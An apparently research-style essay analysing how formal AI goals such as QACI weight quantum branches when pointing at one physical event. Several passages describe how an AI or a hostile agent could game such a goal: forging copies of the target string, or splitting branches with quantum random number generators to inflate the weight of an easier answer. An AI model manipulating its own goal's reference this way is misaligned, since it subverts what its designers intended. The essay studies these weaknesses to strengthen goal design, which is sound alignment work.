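# Weighting quantum branches when a formal goal refers to one physical event

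## Goals that name a physical event, and why quantum branching gives them many candidates

A formal goal is a goal given to an AI as a mathematical expression, with no words for it to interpret. Some researchers who propose such goals want them to refer to one physical event, such as the moment a certain computer writes a certain file. A formula cannot use a name or an address, so they have to identify the event by a string of bits that appears there and, they hope, nowhere else. But if quantum mechanics holds at every scale, without the sudden "collapse" that many textbooks describe, the world keeps dividing into branches that each look like an ordinary world, and the same string appears in a great many of them. Some of these occurrences are trivial variants of the intended event, while others are unrelated to it. The goal therefore needs a rule for how much each occurrence counts, and that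 rule can change what the AI pursues.

### Why point at an event at all

Nobody knows how to write human values directly into the formula, which would be the obvious alternative. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* says that its writer's preferences probably have no simple specification, and that the writer does not know it if one exists. The proposal is to define the value of a world as the judgment the person would reach about it after an idealized process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) works out an early goal of this kind. Christiano did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI, only the first precise specification that would not obviously end terribly.

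A definition like that has to pick out the person who does the reflecting, and it can use a physical event to do so. If the formula can locate a file that the person wrote, it can also locate the person through what caused the file and what followed it. *The formal goal is a pointer*, an essay from April 2024, takes this approach. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI will form a good model of human values anyway, so the goal only needs to point at them firmly, and it does not matter if nobody could ever carry out the computation that the goal describes. The essay also acknowledges that if the pointer misses, the AI maximizes whatever the pointer hit instead. One reader objected that many people may not have the right values to point at, which is a fair worry about whom to choose, but the weighting problem arises even when the choice of person is perfect.

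Orthogonal, a research organisation that works on such goals, divides the job into building a formal goal that leads to good worlds and designing an AI that takes it as input. The argument for using mathematics rather than ordinary language is that an AI interprets words through its own concepts, which may shift as it learns. Sceptics doubt that mathematics can capture anything as fuzzy as morality. In Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a character asks what happens if the mathematics describes some strange alien world instead of this one. The reply treats that as a separate problem from whether an AI could solve the mathematics.

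Bits make a convenient target because one can specify a string completely without describing atoms. *QACI the problem of blob location* proposes using fixed-length strings as something like coordinates for physical things. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson write out a full goal of this kind, called QACI. It searches all computable worlds for four strings stored on computers: two large blocks of data that help the AI work out where it is, a question, and the answer somebody later gives. They expect that in a quantum universe, the later world states their formula ranges over will correspond to branches.

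### Amplitudes, decoherence and branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, a mathematical object that fixes how probable each result of each measurement is. A state can be a superposition, meaning a sum of other states, each multiplied by a complex number, its amplitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) uses an experiment with two outcomes, A and B, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. A suitable state before the measurement is

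0.577 |A⟩ + 0.816 |B⟩

and squaring the sizes of the two amplitudes gives back 1/3 and 2/3, up to rounding. That squaring is the Born rule.

Interference shows that the state does not merely describe ignorance about whether the system is really in A or really in B. When a particle can reach a spot on a screen through either of two slits, the amplitudes for the two routes add before the squaring. Suppose each route contributes an amplitude of 0.1. Either route alone would give a probability of 0.01, but the two together give 0.2² = 0.04, or zero if one amplitude has the opposite sign. Mere ignorance about which slit the particle used would give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in both cases.

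Yet nobody sees tables and laptops interfere. To see why, include the measuring device in the description. A device that reads "A" when the system is in A, and "B" when it is in B, must by the linearity of the theory do this to the superposition:

0.577 |A; ready⟩ + 0.816 |B; ready⟩ → 0.577 |A; reads A⟩ + 0.816 |B; reads B⟩

Then a person looks at the dial, and the person's state divides in the same way. So do the states of the air and the light in the room, which carry off traces of the result. Someone would have to reverse every trace to make the two terms interfere again. Decoherence is the process by which parts of a quantum state stop interfering noticeably with each other. A branch is a part that decoherence has separated and that behaves like a classical world. The Born measure of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, which here is 1/3 for the branch in which the device reads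 A. The measures of all branches add up to 1. People inside a branch cannot feel its measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everything looks equally bright however small the measure is.

All of this assumes that collapse never happens as a physical process. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) argues that physicists already use quantum theory without collapse, that there is no evidence for physical collapse, and that no rival theory yet reproduces the full range of quantum theory's predictions. He also grants that experiments in the next few decades might vindicate a collapse theory, which would eliminate most of the branches and most of the problem.

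### The weight of a history

A goal that refers to a file and to what happened next needs the weight of a sequence of events. Physicists call such a sequence a history, and *Some Recent Developments in the Decoherent Histories Approach to Quantum Theory* gives its weight as

Tr(C ρ C†)

The letter ρ (rho) stands for the initial state, in the form of a matrix. C stands for the history. *Conditions for Macrorealism for Systems Described by Many-Valued Variables* (2020) writes it out as a chain of projection operators at successive times:

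C = Pₙ(tₙ) … P₂(t₂) P₁(t₁)

Each P acts like a yes-or-no question, keeping the part of the state for which the answer is yes and deleting the rest. The earliest P is on the right because it acts first, and the time in brackets accounts for the ordinary evolution of the state up to that moment. C† is the adjoint of C, which here is the same chain in reverse order. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix to give a single number. For a state like the one above, that number is the squared length of what remains after every P has acted.

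In the two-outcome example, the question "A?" leaves 0.577 |A⟩, which has weight 1/3. If the experimenter then makes an independent measurement with even odds, the histories "A, then heads" and "A, then tails" each have weight 1/6.

Why insist that the history has decohered? Take two histories C₁ and C₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, and ask for the weight of "one or the other". Putting C₁ + C₂ into the formula gives

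w₁ + w₂ + 2 Re Tr(C₁ ρ C₂†)

where Re means the real part. The last term is interference, the same extra piece that turned 0.02 into 0.04 at the screen. While it is sizeable, the weights do not behave like shares of anything. Decoherence makes it negligible, and then they add as probabilities do. *Quantum logic and decohering histories* points out that this interference depends on both the initial state and the law by which the state evolves. Physics therefore settles whether a given set of histories decoheres, though somebody still has to choose the set.

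### No exact number of branches

Branches do not appear in the equations of quantum mechanics. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, compares them to tigers, which are real but are not on the list of fundamental particles. Both are patterns in something more basic, with blurred edges. Laboratory experiments cause branching, and so does radiation that strikes a living cell, but the main source is chaos, which amplifies microscopic differences until they affect the weather. Branching does not happen in discrete steps. One can impose a grid and count the cells, but a finer grid would work as well, and there is no finest one, because interference returns gradually as the description gets more detailed.

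Refinement means describing the same branches in finer detail, so that one branch becomes several. Wallace gives the example of a description with 100 branches that becomes one with 10,000 at a smaller scale. Refinement can also change the ratios between branch counts, so sunny branches might outnumber rainy ones two to one on one grid but not on the next. Combined Born measure is much more stable. In Wallace's illustration, the branches in which tomorrow is sunny can have a combined weight of 0.7, and this figure is very nearly exact even though there is no definite number of such branches.

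Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, objects that no procedure takes a complete quantum state and returns its branches. Of the two recent proposals he examines, one always gives a unique answer but depends on a free parameter, and the other allows several incompatible answers for the same state. *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) adds that approximately decoherent histories can far outnumber the records that would distinguish them, and its results suggest that branches cannot keep splitting forever without interfering with one another. By contrast, *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends a revised way of counting that uses branches of equal amplitude as its units.

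### A laptop at noon

Suppose a laptop writes a random-looking string of 1,000 bits to its disk at noon, and its user then types a message. A formal goal contains the string. In words, the goal is for the AI to do what the user types next. We call the string the pattern. The target event is the physical event the goal's authors meant, which here is the writing of that string on that laptop at that noon.

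By one o'clock the noon branch has split many times. All of these later branches have the target event in their past, and the authors have no reason to exclude any of them. But the user typed "yes" in some branches and "no" in others, where a tiny difference grew large enough to matter. So the goal needs weights for these branches even without any impostors.

A chance copy is an occurrence of the pattern that noise or fluctuation produces, with no link to the target event. For example, electrical noise in an unrelated machine's memory could spell out the same 1,000 bits. If each bit is random like a fair coin toss, the probability for any one stretch of memory is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. In a theory without collapse, the copy does exist in some branches, and this figure is their Born measure. In those branches, the string is followed by junk or somebody else's text.

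A made copy is one that another agent produces on purpose. Anyone who learns the string can write it to another disk and put a message of their own after it. A longer string gives hardly any protection, because this copying doesn't depend on luck. *QACI the problem of blob location* similarly distinguishes "naive" mislocations, where the formula picks out something useless, from adversarial ones, where an agent fills as much of its future as it can with easily found fakes. That agent could be, for example, a distant alien or the AI itself, trying to make its own job easier. As a partial guard, Leake and Persson build in a preference for the occurrence closest in time.

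How the laptop got its string also matters. If it used a quantum random number generator, then, as the same post observes, the string came out differently in other branches. Those branches contain the same laptop and user at the same noon, but the pattern does not occur in them.

Hardly any of this would come up in a single world of limited size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number of particles in a person and the immediate surroundings at about 10³³. If each particle produced a new random string of 1,000 bits every nanosecond for a year, there would be about 3 × 10⁴⁹ attempts, and the expected number of matches with a given 1,000-bit file would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁵². For practical purposes, there would be no chance copies and only one continuation of the noon event, so only the made copies would need to be dealt with. With many branches, rare things no longer need luck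 to exist. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes that point about life: if many histories are actual, the rare ones that contain life are among them. The same is true of the rare histories that contain a stray copy of a file.

### Four tests for a weighting rule

We call a goal's reference stable if its weight stays on the target event under the four tests below. These tests are our proposal and are not established in the literature. We arrived at them by asking how each kind of occurrence could move weight away from the laptop or distort the weights within its future.

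1. Does the weight of copies shrink as the pattern grows? Going from 1,000 bits to 1,100 makes each chance match about 10³⁰ times less probable. If the rule takes no notice of that, the authors cannot buy safety with a longer string. Made copies are harder, since copying 1,100 bits costs an attacker almost nothing extra.

2. Do later, unrelated splittings leave the weights alone? Say the user types "yes" in one branch and "no" in another of equal Born measure. Afterwards, in the "no" branch only, a laboratory down the road runs ten two-way quantum measurements and turns one branch into 1,024. Nothing about the message has changed. A rule that now favours "no" by 1,024 to one has failed.

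3. Is it impossible to gain weight by splitting or copying? Here somebody does it deliberately. A person who wants "no" to win might run those ten measurements for that very reason, or might write the string, followed by "no", on a million disks. A rule can be proof against the first trick and wide open to the second.

4. Does the rule give an answer although the number of branches is vague? If the result moves when someone describes the same branches as 100 or as 10,000, the expression was never a complete formal goal. It still contains a choice that its authors did not make, and the AI would have to make it for them.

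## QACI: finding one file among all computable worlds

QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. In Leake's account, a computer generates a large random file, the "question", and a person looks at it straight away. The file is noise, so nothing much happens. Had it contained a readable request, the person would have worked on it for perhaps a week and then stored a reply, the "answer". The AI's goal depends on the reply the person would have stored if the file had contained the words "return a good scoring of actions". The AI has to find an action that scores highly under that reply.

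The week lies in the AI's past, so the AI cannot pressure the person during it. Leake took this idea from PreDCA, an earlier proposal for an AI that identifies and assists the human who launched it. The reply may also be a formula that calls for further rounds of question and answer, which lets the person pass notes to another hypothetical version of themselves and reflect for far longer than a week.

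The formula has to find the computer, the file and the week by summing over all computable worlds.

### From a starting tape to weighted world-states

Leake and Persson begin with a set of world-states, complete snapshots of a universe at one moment. One distribution gives a mass to each possible initial world-state, α. Given a universe that starts at α and any world-state in it, another function spreads mass over the world-states that could follow that one.

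They sketch both with a universal quantum Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine has a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states with fixed rules for what to do next. A world-state consists of the tape, the internal state and the head's position. The quantum version holds a superposition of world-states, and each time step turns one superposition into the next. The machine is universal because, for any quantum algorithm, some starting tape makes the machine run it. If an algorithm can reproduce our physics, at least one tape runs it. Leake uses a quantum machine because a classical one might need exponentially many steps to reach a world like ours.

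The number of steps matters because later steps get less weight. Leake considers halving the weight at every step and rejects it, on the ground that an exponentially small weight should count as not existing at all. The chosen weight for step n is

w(n) = (6/π²) / (n + 1)²

where 6/π² makes the weights add up to 1. At step one million this is about 6 × 10⁻¹³, whereas repeated halving would leave about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Leake concedes that other exponents would work and that one simply has to pick something.

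The same function, w, sets the mass of each starting tape, with the tape read as a binary number. A tape with L bits is a number of roughly 2ᴸ, so its mass is roughly 4⁻ᴸ. Universes with short starting tapes therefore dominate, much as they do under the universal distribution, a prior that gives more weight to whatever short programs produce.

### Where the squaring happens

For the future function, write s(n, ω) for the squared size of the amplitude that the machine gives to world-state ω (omega) after n steps from α. Then the mass of ω₂ in the future of ω₁ is, in slightly simplified notation,

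Fut(ω₁, ω₂) = c · Σ w(n₁) w(n₂) s(n₁, ω₁) s(n₁ + n₂, ω₂)

with the sum running over all n₁ and n₂. The constant c makes the masses in the future of α itself add up to 1.

So the formula squares amplitudes before it sums over steps. Within a single step count, it first adds the amplitudes of different computational routes to the same snapshot, as in the two-slit experiment, and then squares the total. All later sums are of these squares. Adding the values of s for all the snapshots in a branch at a given step gives that branch's Born measure.

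The last factor is a problem, though, because it starts again from α, and the path to ω₂ need not pass through ω₁. Leake and Persson also describe the formula as finding paths from α to ω₁ and then longer paths from α to ω₂. On our reading, the formula therefore does not check whether world-state ω₁ led to ω₂.

Suppose the world splits before noon into branches L and R, with Born measure 1/2 each, and the laptop's file exists only in L. By one o'clock, L has become L′ and R has become R′. As given in the previous section, the weight of a history is 1/2 for "L, then L′" and zero for "L, then R′". But Fut multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 in both cases, so apart from the time weights, R′ counts as the future of L just as much as L′ does.

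The obvious repair, starting the second stretch of computation at ω₁, would bring the formula close to the weight of a history. But it would force the computation through a single snapshot of the whole tape, which is much finer than a branch. A branch that contains a laptop on a desk is a superposition of a huge number of snapshots, and allowing only one of them would destroy interference that ordinary matter depends on. The intermediate step would have to let through a whole branch. These problems don't invalidate the larger design, since the later parts accept any future function of the right form, and Leake does not express strong confidence in the physical definitions.

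### Extracting a string and replacing it

The goal locates an n-bit string b using pairs of programs. The extraction program f takes a world-state and returns a string and a record τ of everything else. The insertion program g takes a string and τ and rebuilds a world-state. The pair qualifies if f returns b from the actual world-state and if, whenever g inserts any other n-bit string, f returns that string and the same τ. The second condition rules out a program that prints b whatever the world contains. It also gives the goal its counterfactuals, because g can replace the noise with a readable request.

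The mass of each location is a sum of terms of the form

K(f, g | ξ) · δ(ω) · 2⁻ⁿ · SimilarPasts(ω, ω′) / (running time of f + running time of g)

Here δ(ω) (delta) is the mass of the world-state in whichever future the goal is searching. ω′ is the world-state that g builds with a replacement string, and the factor 2⁻ⁿ averages over all possible replacements. K is a simplicity weight. Leake and Persson suggest a definition under which each extra bit of program again divides the weight by four. They let f and g share information, so the length of a fact that both programs need counts only once. All the searches share a hint, ξ (xi), which might describe how to read a specific laptop's memory out of the physics. Each search would then need only a date and a memory range.

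K is needed to give little weight to programs that supply the wanted string themselves. In our own example, an extraction program f reads 1,000 blank cells and flips every cell where the wanted string has a 1. It "finds" the string in any blank stretch of tape, and a matching g can insert any replacement, so the pair passes the test. But f has to contain all 1,000 bits, which multiplies the pair's weight by about 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰². Directions to a real laptop may be long, but they do not get longer when the string does. The first of the four tests against such tricks requires that they weigh less as the pattern gets longer, and the goal passes it. The example also shows why Leake refuses to put the identifying data into the shared hint. If the data were there, a program could return it as a constant with almost no loss of weight.

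Dividing by running time is a much milder penalty than the one for program length. Running a thousand times longer divides a program's weight by 1,000, about the same reduction as adding five bits to its length (4⁵ = 1,024).

SimilarPasts is meant to keep the altered world close to the real one, so that replacing the file does not also replace the person. It sums, over possible earlier world-states, the mass that each sends to ω and to ω′. Because it uses Fut, it has the same missing link. Two world-states that occur at the same steps with the same squared amplitudes get the same score, whether they share a past up to the last second or diverged before the Earth formed. If Fut were repaired, SimilarPasts could work as intended.

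### From the observations to a score

The full goal has two more strings, called the observations. Leake and Persson would fill them with material such as an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and a copy of a language model. People produce one observation before the question exists and the other after the question but before the AI is launched. The calculation then runs as follows.

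1. Choose a starting tape α and a shared hint ξ, each with its weight.
2. Search the future of α for the earlier observation.
3. Search the future of that world-state for the question and for the later observation. Discard the case unless the later observation lies in the question's future more than the question lies in its future.
4. Use the insertion program to replace the question with the readable request.
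5. For every possible answer, search the future of the altered world-state for a signed copy of it.
6. Read each answer as a piece of mathematics. Keep those that give a scoring function over actions, and rescale their weights to add up to 1.
7. Combine the scoring functions from all the cases, for example by averaging.

The comparison in step 3 should place the question between the two observations. With the current definition of Fut, the comparison establishes their order in time but not that they are on the same branch, so the later observation could come from a world in which nobody generated that question.

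The signatures in step 5 keep the search from returning whichever answers are easiest to find, such as the string of zeros on every blank disk. The person attaches a long code computed from the answer and the request together. The code has 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes, so a stray disk will not contain it by luck. Because the code depends on the request, it also provides evidence of which request the answer is for, which makes up for some of what Fut fails to check.

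However, the code is long but not complex. Anyone who has the answer and the request can compute it. An extraction program can too, and could then use the flipping trick to "find" a short answer on blank tape. Only the running-time penalty discourages this, so Leake and Persson require a function that would take too long for the proper extraction programs to compute. By our calculation, a code that takes 10¹⁵ steps adds only the same penalty as 25 bits of program, so a fake that saves more than 25 bits elsewhere would still have a lower total penalty. They suggest that a later version might formally check that the extraction programs are not computing the code.

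The rescaling in step 6 also has a drawback. Leake and Persson do not want to penalise a location of the question merely because its answer is hard to find, since a good answer might take a lot of complicated work. But suppose the right laptop has 90% of the question weight and a spurious location has 10%. Signed answers might have a total mass of 10⁻⁹ after the right question and 10⁻²⁰⁰ after the spurious one, where they exist only by fluke. Without rescaling, the spurious location would contribute practically nothing, but rescaling gives its flukes the full 10%. The result then depends entirely on the observations and the question having already singled out the right location.

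### Keeping only the heaviest world-state

For each pair of programs, the search formula keeps only the highest-mass world-state among those in which they find the wanted string. If several tie exactly, it keeps all the tied ones. Leake and Persson use this rule to prefer the occurrence closest in time, as a guard against later copies. The time weights favour earlier world-states when all else is equal, but in a quantum universe the mass also includes a squared amplitude, so the earliest world-state may not have the highest mass.

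Suppose a laboratory makes 100 independent measurements, each with probability 0.9 of "up" and 0.1 of "down", and records the results. The sequence with the largest Born measure is 100 ups, at 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. A particular sequence with exactly 90 ups has measure 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly 3.5 billion times less. But there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sequences, and their total measure is about 0.13. The sequences with 84 to 96 ups have a total measure of about 0.97. Anyone in the laboratory should therefore expect a result in that range, but a rule that selects the sequence with the largest measure picks 100 ups.

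This may do little harm for the question file. A world-state at noon in which every measurement had its likeliest outcome would be strange, but it would still contain the right laptop and the right person. The effect on the answers is different, because each possible answer is a separate string with its own search. Its weight therefore comes from its own heaviest world-state and doesn't depend on the total Born measure of the branches that contain it.

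Suppose the person stores "no" if all 100 results were up and "yes" otherwise, and every other factor is equal. Summing squared amplitudes favours "yes" by about 38,000 to one. If we take the maximum instead, the heaviest "no" world-state has a squared amplitude of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the heaviest "yes" sequence, with a single down, has about 3 × 10⁻⁶. This favours "no" by nine to one, provided the 100 probabilities differ by some minute amount, as real ones would. If they are exactly equal, all 100 sequences with a single down tie for heaviest, the rule keeps them all, and "yes" is favoured by about eleven to one. It is hard to see why a goal should depend on such minute differences in probability.

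Slower answers also get less weight, because the surroundings keep branching while the person thinks, and every split leaves less measure for any one snapshot. If one answer takes an hour longer than another and the surroundings divide evenly in two 100 times in that hour, the slower answer's heaviest world-state is lighter by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Real surroundings would divide far more often. Leake chose a quadratic time weight to avoid exponential penalties of this kind, and Leake and Persson hope that the mass of our own world-state is not exponentially small. That hope may be reasonable for a sum over many snapshots, but it fails for a single one, where an answer typed without thought would outweigh one reached after a week of reflection.

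The maximum rule gives a mixed result on the second test. Splittings after an answer is on the disk don't change its weight, since the heaviest world-state is the one from before they happened. Splittings before that point make the answer lighter, whereas under branch counting they would make it heavier. Ten measurements with even odds in the "no" branch, just before the person saves the file, make "no" lighter by a factor of 1,024. The rule therefore also does badly on the third test, because somebody who wants "no" to win can resolve to run ten measurements whenever the person is about to save "yes".

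Although branches are vague, the formula gives a definite answer because the tape fixes what counts as one snapshot. But a different encoding of the same physics would divide the same branch into different snapshots, and the heaviest one might then contain a different answer. The goal averages over encodings and gives shorter ones more weight, so which answer prevails depends partly on how long each encoding is.

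If the sum replaced the maximum, an attacker would have to rely on a fake answer lasting a long time. Once the programs are fixed, each world-state yields only one reading, so putting many copies in it gains nothing. The time weights from step T onward add up to about 0.6/T. Suppose a genuine answer appears one week after the question, and a fake overwrites it after ten weeks and then lasts forever. If the Born measures are equal, the genuine answer has about nine times the weight of the fake. If the fake arrives after only two weeks, the two have equal weight. This weakness is real but far smaller than the exponential penalties of the maximum. One could also take the earliest occurrence along each history and add the squared amplitudes across histories, which would exclude later occurrences without rewarding unusually heavy world-states.

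The maximum protects less than it appears to, because the goal applies it separately to each pair of programs and then sums over the pairs. An attacker can arrange a copy so that a shorter extraction program finds it but not the laptop's file. The attacker's copy may then be the closest in time of those the program finds. If the program is 20 bits shorter than the directions to the laptop, it starts with an advantage of 4²⁰, or about 10¹².

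### Mislocation by accident and on purpose

Leake hopes that averaging will neutralise naive mislocations, such as strings produced by random fluctuations. If the stray scoring functions are unrelated to each other, they raise the average score of every action by about the same amount, and the genuine ones still determine the ranking. This is plausible if the strays are unbiased, but some may not be, because the simplicity weight favours short answers and a short formula such as "prefer the longest action" could come from many accidental locations at once.

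The agent behind an adversarial mislocation would make all its fakes favour the same actions. Leake expects most such fakes to come from unfriendly superintelligences, either alien or built on Earth, possibly including some that QACI brings about. Somebody might launch such a superintelligence during the hypothetical week. Leake hopes that the people answering the questions would work out a decision theory that deals with the threat. Leake also considers replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule meant to resist threats. A bargaining rule might limit what an attacker can extort with a given share of the weight, but it would not reduce that share.

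Quantum branching gives an attacker an extra option. An alien that knows nothing about the laptop could use a quantum random number generator to write a random 1,000-bit string, then add its own message. Across the resulting branches, it would write every possible string, including the right one. Leake leaves open whether many-worlds lets unaligned superintelligences forge any question or observation this way and so capture the AI's search, and asks for help from someone who understands physics better. The answer depends on how much a branch with the right string counts, and by Born measure such a branch has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the alien's original measure.

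Leake suggests two possible defences. One is to let the observations draw on live data, perhaps the whole internet, instead of a fixed string, though this has its own security risks. The other is to tie the question's world-state to the one in which the AI acts.

### The proposal since 2023

When Orthogonal announced itself, QACI was its main agenda, and it expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake also set up an index, *the QACI alignment plan*, to track the research. The mathematics does not seem to have progressed much. In April 2026, Leake's list of posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name carado, included no version of the formulas later than the one Leake and Persson published. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends the approach but acknowledges that QACI has "lots of problems".

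Leake's attention shifted to the prior, the initial weighting of hypotheses. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, the most recent post on that list, calls malignancy in the prior a strong crux for designing goals. The worry, closely related to adversarial mislocation, is that weighting hypotheses by program length gives too much influence to those that contain hostile agents. The post sketches a chatbot that tries to output what its user would conclude after long reflection. To model the user, the post proposes replacing the distribution over programs with a distribution over what the user believes, which the user's statements narrow down. Leake describes the formulas as mostly "pseudomath".

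## Counting branches

QACI takes its weights from squared amplitudes, but a formal goal doesn't have to. If all branches are equally real, counting them may seem more natural, so that an event in two thirds of the branches gets two thirds of the weight. Neil Graham discussed a rule of this kind in 1973, and physicists and philosophers have argued about branch counting ever since. They want to know what somebody in a branching world should expect to see. Someone writing a goal only has to decide how much each occurrence of the goal's string counts, and is free to pick a rule that makes bad predictions. Even so, most of the objections to branch counting also apply to goals.

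### Equal weight for every branch

The simplest version gives equal weight to every branch that exists at a given time. Suppose a laboratory makes ten independent measurements, each with probability 0.9 of "up" and 0.1 of "down", and each possible sequence of results gives one branch. There are then 1,024 branches.

| Number of ups | Branches | Share of branches | Born measure |
|---|---|---|---|
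| 0 to 3 | 176 | 17% | 0.00001 |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 66% | 0.013 |
| 7 | 120 | 12% | 0.057 |
| 8 to 10 | 56 | 5% | 0.930 |

Experimenters who make such measurements nearly always get eight or more ups. Only 56 of the 1,024 branches contain such a result, so someone who used the count to set probabilities would expect fewer. The count would be the same if the probability of "up" were 0.5 or 0.999, because the amplitudes don't affect it unless one of them is zero.

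Because branch counting ignores amplitude, a long string no longer gives the protection it should. In an example of our own, a laptop writes 1,000 bits and gets each one wrong with probability 10⁻²⁰. In the next room is a blank disk whose bits each flip spontaneously with the same probability. By Born measure, the laptop writes the right string in all but about 10⁻¹⁷ of the total. The blank disk needs about 500 flips to end up with the same string, which has a measure of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under branch counting, each disk has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches, one for each configuration, because every bit has two outcomes with non-zero amplitude. Exactly one of those configurations is the string, so the laptop and the blank disk contain it in the same share of branches. A longer string shrinks both shares by the same factor, so adding bits doesn't help. Leake's worry about an alien with a quantum random number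 generator would also be justified, since the alien would write the right string in as many branches as the laptop does.

Wallace's best-known argument against the rule is that its weights are inconsistent over time. Suppose a particle comes out up or down, which makes two branches with a weight of 1/2 each. Later, in the up branch only, someone makes a measurement with nine possible results. There are now ten branches, and the particle came out down in only one of them, so the weight of "down" has dropped from 1/2 to 1/10, although nothing further has happened in that branch.

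Probabilities cannot behave like this. The later probability of "down" has to equal

P(down later | down earlier) · P(down earlier) + P(down later | up earlier) · P(up earlier)

which is 1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2 = 1/2. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, notes that Sebens and Carroll, among others, think a bookmaker could exploit the inconsistency. It is easy to see how. Before the second measurement, a believer in the rule pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the particle came out down. After the second measurement, but before looking at either result, the same person thinks the ticket is worth 10 cents and sells it back. That loses 40 cents in every branch.

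Because of this inconsistency, a formal goal has to specify a time at which to count branches, and physics provides no basis for choosing one. Summing over all times, as QACI does, gives no finite value if the number of branches doubles at every step. Between steps 100 and 200, the number of branches would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while QACI's time weight falls by a factor of only about four, so later times would increasingly dominate the sum. One could rescale the weights at each time to add up to 1, but the share of "yes" would still depend on how much splitting had happened since the user typed it.

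Counting branches also gives the AI a reason to split them. Suppose a message of "no" would be easier to satisfy than "yes". The AI could adopt a policy of running a quantum random number generator only when it finds that the user typed "no". A thousand two-way measurements would multiply the number of "no" branches by about 10³⁰¹. QACI's question and answer lie in the AI's past, but the AI can still change how many branches contain each answer.

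Branches also have no exact number, as described earlier. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, adds that the number of possible readings on an instrument does not indicate how many branches there are. Thermal fluctuations, scattered light and changes in pressure also cause branching, so each reading occurs in countless branches. Saunders also asks which branches to count. Counting every branch that the description allows makes the result independent of the quantum state, while counting only those with non-zero amplitude means that a tiny change in the state can greatly change the count.

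A measurement of spin shows the jump. An instrument perfectly aligned with the particle's spin would always read "up", so there would be no "down" branches to count. If the instrument is tilted by a billionth of a degree, "down" gets a tiny amplitude but as many branches as it would have at 45 degrees. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* points out that no real alignment is perfect, so in practice the count never depends on the spin. Plain counting fails all four of our tests.

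### Equal weight at each split

A second rule keeps the weights consistent over time by dividing a branch's weight equally among the new branches whenever it splits. In the example above, "down" keeps its weight of 1/2 whatever happens in other branches, and the nine later branches get 1/18 each. Splits after the user's message therefore don't change the message's weight, so the AI can no longer gain by running a random number generator afterwards.

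Saunders objects that this rule permits signals faster than light, a result credited to McQueen and Vaidman. The following example is ours. Two laboratories share a pair of particles in the state

0.577 |1; a⟩ + 0.577 |2; a⟩ + 0.577 |3; b⟩

The distant experimenters can measure their particle and get 1, 2 or 3, and the local experimenters can measure theirs and get a or b. If the distant experimenters do nothing, the local measurement splits the world in two, and a has a weight of 1/2. If they measure first, there are three branches of weight 1/3, and the local result is a in two of them, so a has a weight of 2/3. With a few hundred pairs, the local experimenters could tell from the frequency of a whether the distant particles had been measured, long before a light signal could reach them. The Born measure of a is 2/3 in both cases.

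The designers of a goal might accept weights that would permit signals nobody can actually send, since a goal is not a theory of physics. They would still have a problem, because the weight in this example depends on which measurement comes first. According to relativity, if the laboratories are far enough apart, observers moving at different velocities will disagree about the order, and none of them is mistaken. The formula would give a weight of 1/2 or 2/3 depending on an arbitrary choice of reference frame.

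The same problem arises within a single laboratory. A branch gets a weight of 1/2 if a two-way split is followed by a nine-way split of the other branch, but 1/10 if all ten branches form in a single split. Since branching doesn't happen in discrete steps, there is often no fact about which of these took place, and the authors would have to decide. If the user's choice will depend on a quantum measurement, an attacker who wants "no" to win can also exploit the rule by arranging in advance for the measurement to have ten distinct results, nine of which lead to "no".

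The rule also doesn't help with chance copies. Each bit the laptop writes still divides the weight equally between the right value and the wrong one, so after 1,000 bits the correct string has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as on the blank disk. The rule passes only one of the four tests, the one about later splittings.

### Counting at the moment of observation

Khawaja thinks philosophers have dismissed branch counting too quickly, and defends a version called Indexed Branch-Counting. It concerns self-locating credence, a person's degree of belief about where in a known world they are. Under this rule, the person should count the branches compatible with their evidence at the time they observe the result.

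For example, suppose a particle comes out up or down, and a second two-way measurement follows only if it came out up. If you look at the first result straight away, there are two branches at that moment, so your credence in "up" should be 1/2. If you keep your eyes closed until after the second measurement, there are three branches, two of them with "up", so your credence should be 2/3. This avoids Wallace's inconsistency because you apply the rule only once, at the time of observation, and then update your beliefs in the usual way. Khawaja picks this moment because only then can anyone check a theory's predictions.

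The main argument for the rule is about accuracy. Take ten branches, with "down" in one and "up" in nine, and suppose that everyone in them has credence x in "down" just before looking. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the squared distance between a credence and the truth. The person in the down branch scores (1 − x)² and the others score x² each, which gives a total of

(1 − x)² + 9x²

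The total is smallest at x = 1/10, where it equals 0.9. At x = 1/2 it is 2.5. In general, the credence that minimises the total is the fraction of branches in which the outcome happens.

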